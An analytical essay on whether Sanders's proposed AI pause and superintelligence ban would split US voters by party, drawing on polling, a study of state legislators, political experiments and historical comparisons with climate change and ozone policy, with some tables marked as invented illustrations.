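1. A prominent partisan, such as Bernie Sanders, takes up the pause.
2. Voters on the other side learn that he supports it and come to see it as his side's policy.
3. Those voters turn against it.
4. Their support falls by more than his followers' support rises.

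An endorsement can polarise opinion (widen the gap between the parties) without reducing overall support. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll in which 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans backed the proposed pause and ban on superintelligence. The table starts with those figures and adds two invented outcomes, assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

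| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the endorsement | 72% | 63% | 9 points | 67.5% |
| Republicans react more | 76% | 53% | 23 points | 64.5% |
| Democrats react more | 82% | 59% | 23 points | 70.5% |

The gap grows by 14 points in both outcomes, but the pause loses support in only one of them. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that an endorsement reduced overall support, though it could still make it harder to pass a bill that needs votes from both parties.

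### Whether voters link the pause to one party

Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, but leading Democrats were slow to join his call for an AI pause. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August on how possible presidential candidates responded. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on halting AI. Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in three states. In September, however, Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

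Republican leaders are divided too, so Republicans who follow the news have heard their own party disagree about AI. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has supported limits on AI in mental health care and insurance decisions. In January he said he didn't want Floridians to become "road kill" in the AI revolution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In September 2026, polls gave conflicting results on which party voters trusted more on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Labow reported that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, so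 the second step of the argument looks incomplete. However, none of these questions measured whether people knew who wanted a pause, and Republicans can't react against Sanders's bill if they have never heard of it.

The best evidence that opponents would turn away is Verasight's June experiment on Sanders's plan for a public fund that would own stock in AI companies. Adding his name to the plan lowered support by 11 points among Republicans and 5 points overall. If Republicans were a third to a half of the sample, the drop among them would by itself lower overall support by 3.7 to 5.5 points. His name therefore seems to have won few new supporters among non-Republicans, as the fourth step predicts.

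Both drops are uncertain. A plan to take half of each company's stock may also remind Republicans of socialism more than a pause would. Common Dreams doesn't say whether the Data for Progress question named Sanders. If it didn't, 63% of Republicans liked the proposal before learning it was his.

### How state legislators came to divide over AI

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how partisanship develops around a new issue. They surveyed 129 state legislators' offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four possible triggers of a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

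In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its passage shows how much the definition of the problem matters. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and met resistance. They then argued that nobody could see inside the "black box", dropped a requirement to prove the software free of bias, and won a unanimous vote in the Republican-dominated legislature. Legislators in both parties disliked secrecy, but they were already divided on race.

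Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to regulate AI even when they agreed about the danger. In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, Republicans opposed requiring some employers to report applicants' race, although the requirement carried no penalties.

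Different groups took part in two Colorado debates on AI. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics supported a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. Republicans split, and some voted for the bill even though it was much stricter than the one their party had rejected a year earlier.

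Legislators also didn't treat facial recognition purely as a question of crime, because the bill covered schools as well as police. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or moving an issue to the policy area where it has the best chance. The move could matter a lot, because 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

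A pause on developing AI meets some of these standards well and others badly. Losing control of a machine is a new problem, so neither party has an old position to defend. But a pause is one of the most formal kinds of regulation. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the pause would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules. In the legislators' survey, Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Some Republicans might therefore oppose the bill no matter who proposed it.

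The public shows a similar pattern. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 9 points for children's safety online, which 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to harm. The environmental message that did best in Britain could therefore split Americans by party more than a message about children would.

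Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the study took part, and its case studies cover only bills that passed, so they leave out any that partisanship blocked. Nobody randomly assigned a bill's wording or witnesses. Insurers would probably have fought the 2021 Colorado bill hard even if six professors had testified for it.

Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a weak rule to prevent a stronger one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step. The same could be true of a declaration that humans must stay in charge of AI, since people can sign it without agreeing on how to keep humans in charge.

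### Why voters hadn't polarised by late 2024

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a politician takes a side on AI. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic statement by an invented politician, who promised to promote AI and automation because they would create jobs. Others read a pessimistic statement that promised to protect workers, or a balanced one that promised both. A control group of 3,304 read no statement.

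Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and could support an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The table shows how much each statement changed those figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
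| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". That is true of the optimistic and balanced statements, but a pause campaign would use something closer to the pessimistic one. People who read the pessimistic statement wanted more intervention but were no more willing to sign.

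The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who began pessimistic, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who began optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic statement increased the share choosing the balanced petition by 3.9 points and the balanced statement increased it by 6.1. Battiston and colleagues count this as a fall in polarisation. They suggest that parties avoid the issue of AI partly because voters hold moderate views and nobody knows who will gain or lose from the technology.

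The experiment measured polarisation by comparing support for opposing petitions, not the views of opposing parties. It also used a fictitious politician, whom readers had no prior reason to like or dislike. The results therefore suggest that political arguments about AI don't necessarily polarise people, but they provide little evidence about the effect of arguments from Trump or Sanders. A follow-up with 2,991 participants about two months later found no lasting effect on policy preferences.

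### Party gaps on repeated questions

Since 2021 Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the gap had closed by June 2025.

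The table compares this with other repeated questions. The figures for local officials come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which is based on surveys of about 500 elected officials before ChatGPT's release and about 500 after it.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | 2025: 51%, 50% | 13 points to 1 |
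| AI should be regulated (local officials) | 2022: Democrats 75%, Republicans 43% | 2023: 84%, 68% | 32 points to 16 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Spring 2026: Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | Summer 2026: 80%, 58% | 24 points to 22 |
| Oppose new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | Spring 2026: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | Summer 2026: 69%, 54% | 18 points to 15 |

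None of these gaps grew. But Democrats' concern had been rising since 2021, while Republicans' had fallen by 9 points since 2023, so their equal concern in 2025 may only mark the point where the two trends crossed. If both trends continued, the parties would separate again. Concern among all adults was 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), but that average could stay the same if Democrats became more worried and Republicans less.

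The Annenberg surveys are a better guide to 2026, but they are imprecise. If the two surveys are treated as separate polls, the change in the partisan gap on regulation has a margin of error of about 10 points. Using a panel makes the estimate more precise, but the surveys could still have missed a modest widening. Both also ended before Sanders announced his bill.

Republicans and Democrats moved further apart in their views of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which rates the reputations of well-known firms, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia's and Meta's scores also rose among Republicans relative to Democrats. Anthropic entered the poll in 2026, and its scores differed by only 1 point between the parties, even though the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies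 to stop using its products.

In the poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said that their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The newspaper nevertheless took the poll as evidence that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies.

A company's reputation, concern about AI and support for a pause are different things. A Republican may admire OpenAI for keeping America ahead, but worry about what AI will do to his children and want a pause. A Democrat may dislike OpenAI for chasing profit, but oppose a pause because she wants better medical research. Even if the gap between the parties' ratings of AI companies keeps growing, that won't necessarily mean they are splitting over a pause.

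Trust in regulators follows a different partisan pattern, which may depend on who is president. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubt about the government as a reversal. Sanders's pause would end once a federal regulator had written its rules, so Democrats who distrust the current administration might support the pause but fear the rules that would follow.

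### Polls since Sanders announced his bill

*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters, starting the day after Trump's posts calling AI risk a hoax. In the poll, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy. The parties were much closer on putting safety ahead of innovation, which 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans favored. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump as president, but 42% were unsure about his AI policy. Those undecided Republicans are probably the ones he could most easily persuade against a pause.

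Competition with China divides opinion on AI more than the technology's dangers do. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) summarised a Politico poll from the same week in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. People were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. In the legislators study's terms, a pause may become partisan when it shifts from a safety issue to a national security issue, even if no Democrat endorses it.

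In the AP-NORC poll in late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap in the Data for Progress poll was only 9 points, but that poll asked about a bill rather than the speed of development, so the difference doesn't show that the month's arguments had split the parties.

The timing of the Data for Progress poll also limits what it can show. Its results came out on 9 September, before Trump's posts and two weeks before Sanders unveiled the bill itself. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported the unveiling on 23 September. No pollster appears to have repeated the question since, or to have published results by party on a pause since the November midterms. Until one does, we can't tell whether Sanders's endorsement polarised opinion on a pause.

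### Climate change and the ozone layer

People who fear that AI will become a partisan issue often have climate change in mind. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008, Democrats were over 30 percentage points more likely to say so. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, had become the best-known campaigner on the issue, so his advocacy is an obvious possible cause of the split.

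Yet most of the gap opened because Democrats became more convinced that warming had begun. Republicans' belief fell much less, so the public as a whole became more likely to accept it. If Gore did polarise the issue, he may still have increased belief overall.

Damage to the ozone layer divided the parties far less. Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals responsible, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. This fits the idea that the messenger's party matters, since a Republican president had supported an environmental cause.

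But ozone depletion and climate change differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that. A small number of companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. The parties were also less hostile to each other in 1987 than in 2008. Republicans might have opposed costly climate policies even if Gore had stayed silent. An AI pause resembles the ozone case in that only a few companies build the most advanced systems, but those companies would have no substitute to sell during a pause.

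### Endorsers from both parties

Campaigns usually try to avoid a partisan split by pairing endorsers from the left and right, as the Future of Life Institute did when it put Bannon and Sanders on one stage. A voter who knows that both men want AI restrained has less reason to see restraint as a left-wing policy.

There is little direct evidence that pairing endorsers from both parties works. In a 2018 experiment on voter registration, support from both parties' leaders had no measurable benefit. Adding Anthony Fauci to Trump's endorsement of a Covid vaccine did cancel the harm Trump's name had caused. But Fauci was a doctor rather than a leading Democrat, so he may have helped because people trusted him on vaccines.

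One member of a bipartisan pair can also later disown their joint endorsement. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared together in an advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Gingrich called the appearance the dumbest thing he had done in recent years. This gave Republicans who had noticed the advertisement a new reason to think that climate action was a Democratic cause.

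Researchers could test whether audiences notice the pairing or only the name they dislike. They would randomly show Republicans a description of a pause with no endorser, with Bannon, with Sanders or with both. These figures are invented:

| Endorser | Republican support |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Bannon | 63% |
| Sanders | 52% |
| Both | 61% |

Bannon adds 3 points and Sanders takes away 8. If people simply added up their reactions to the two names, support with both would be 55%. It is 61%, so the pairing itself is worth 6 points:

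pairing effect = both − Bannon − Sanders + none = 61 − 63 − 52 + 60 = 6.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the study would need about 2,200 Republicans in each group. That is twice as many as a simple comparison would need, because all four results contain chance error. The researchers should also ask people afterwards who supported the policy. If most Republicans remembered only Sanders, the campaign would know that they hadn't taken in the pairing.

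Even in this favourable example, Republicans like the pause slightly better when Bannon alone endorses it. The campaign would include Sanders to appeal to Democrats, but Bannon might put them off. The campaign therefore needs to run the same test on Democrats.

Bannon and Sanders may not be the best pair to endorse a pause. A Republican sponsored the law that Idaho passed unanimously, and six academics backed Colorado's pause on facial recognition. Legislators voted on those measures, and they hear testimony that most voters never see. Still, a Republican governor and a panel of scientists would give conservative voters a reason to listen without involving Sanders, whom they have opposed for years.
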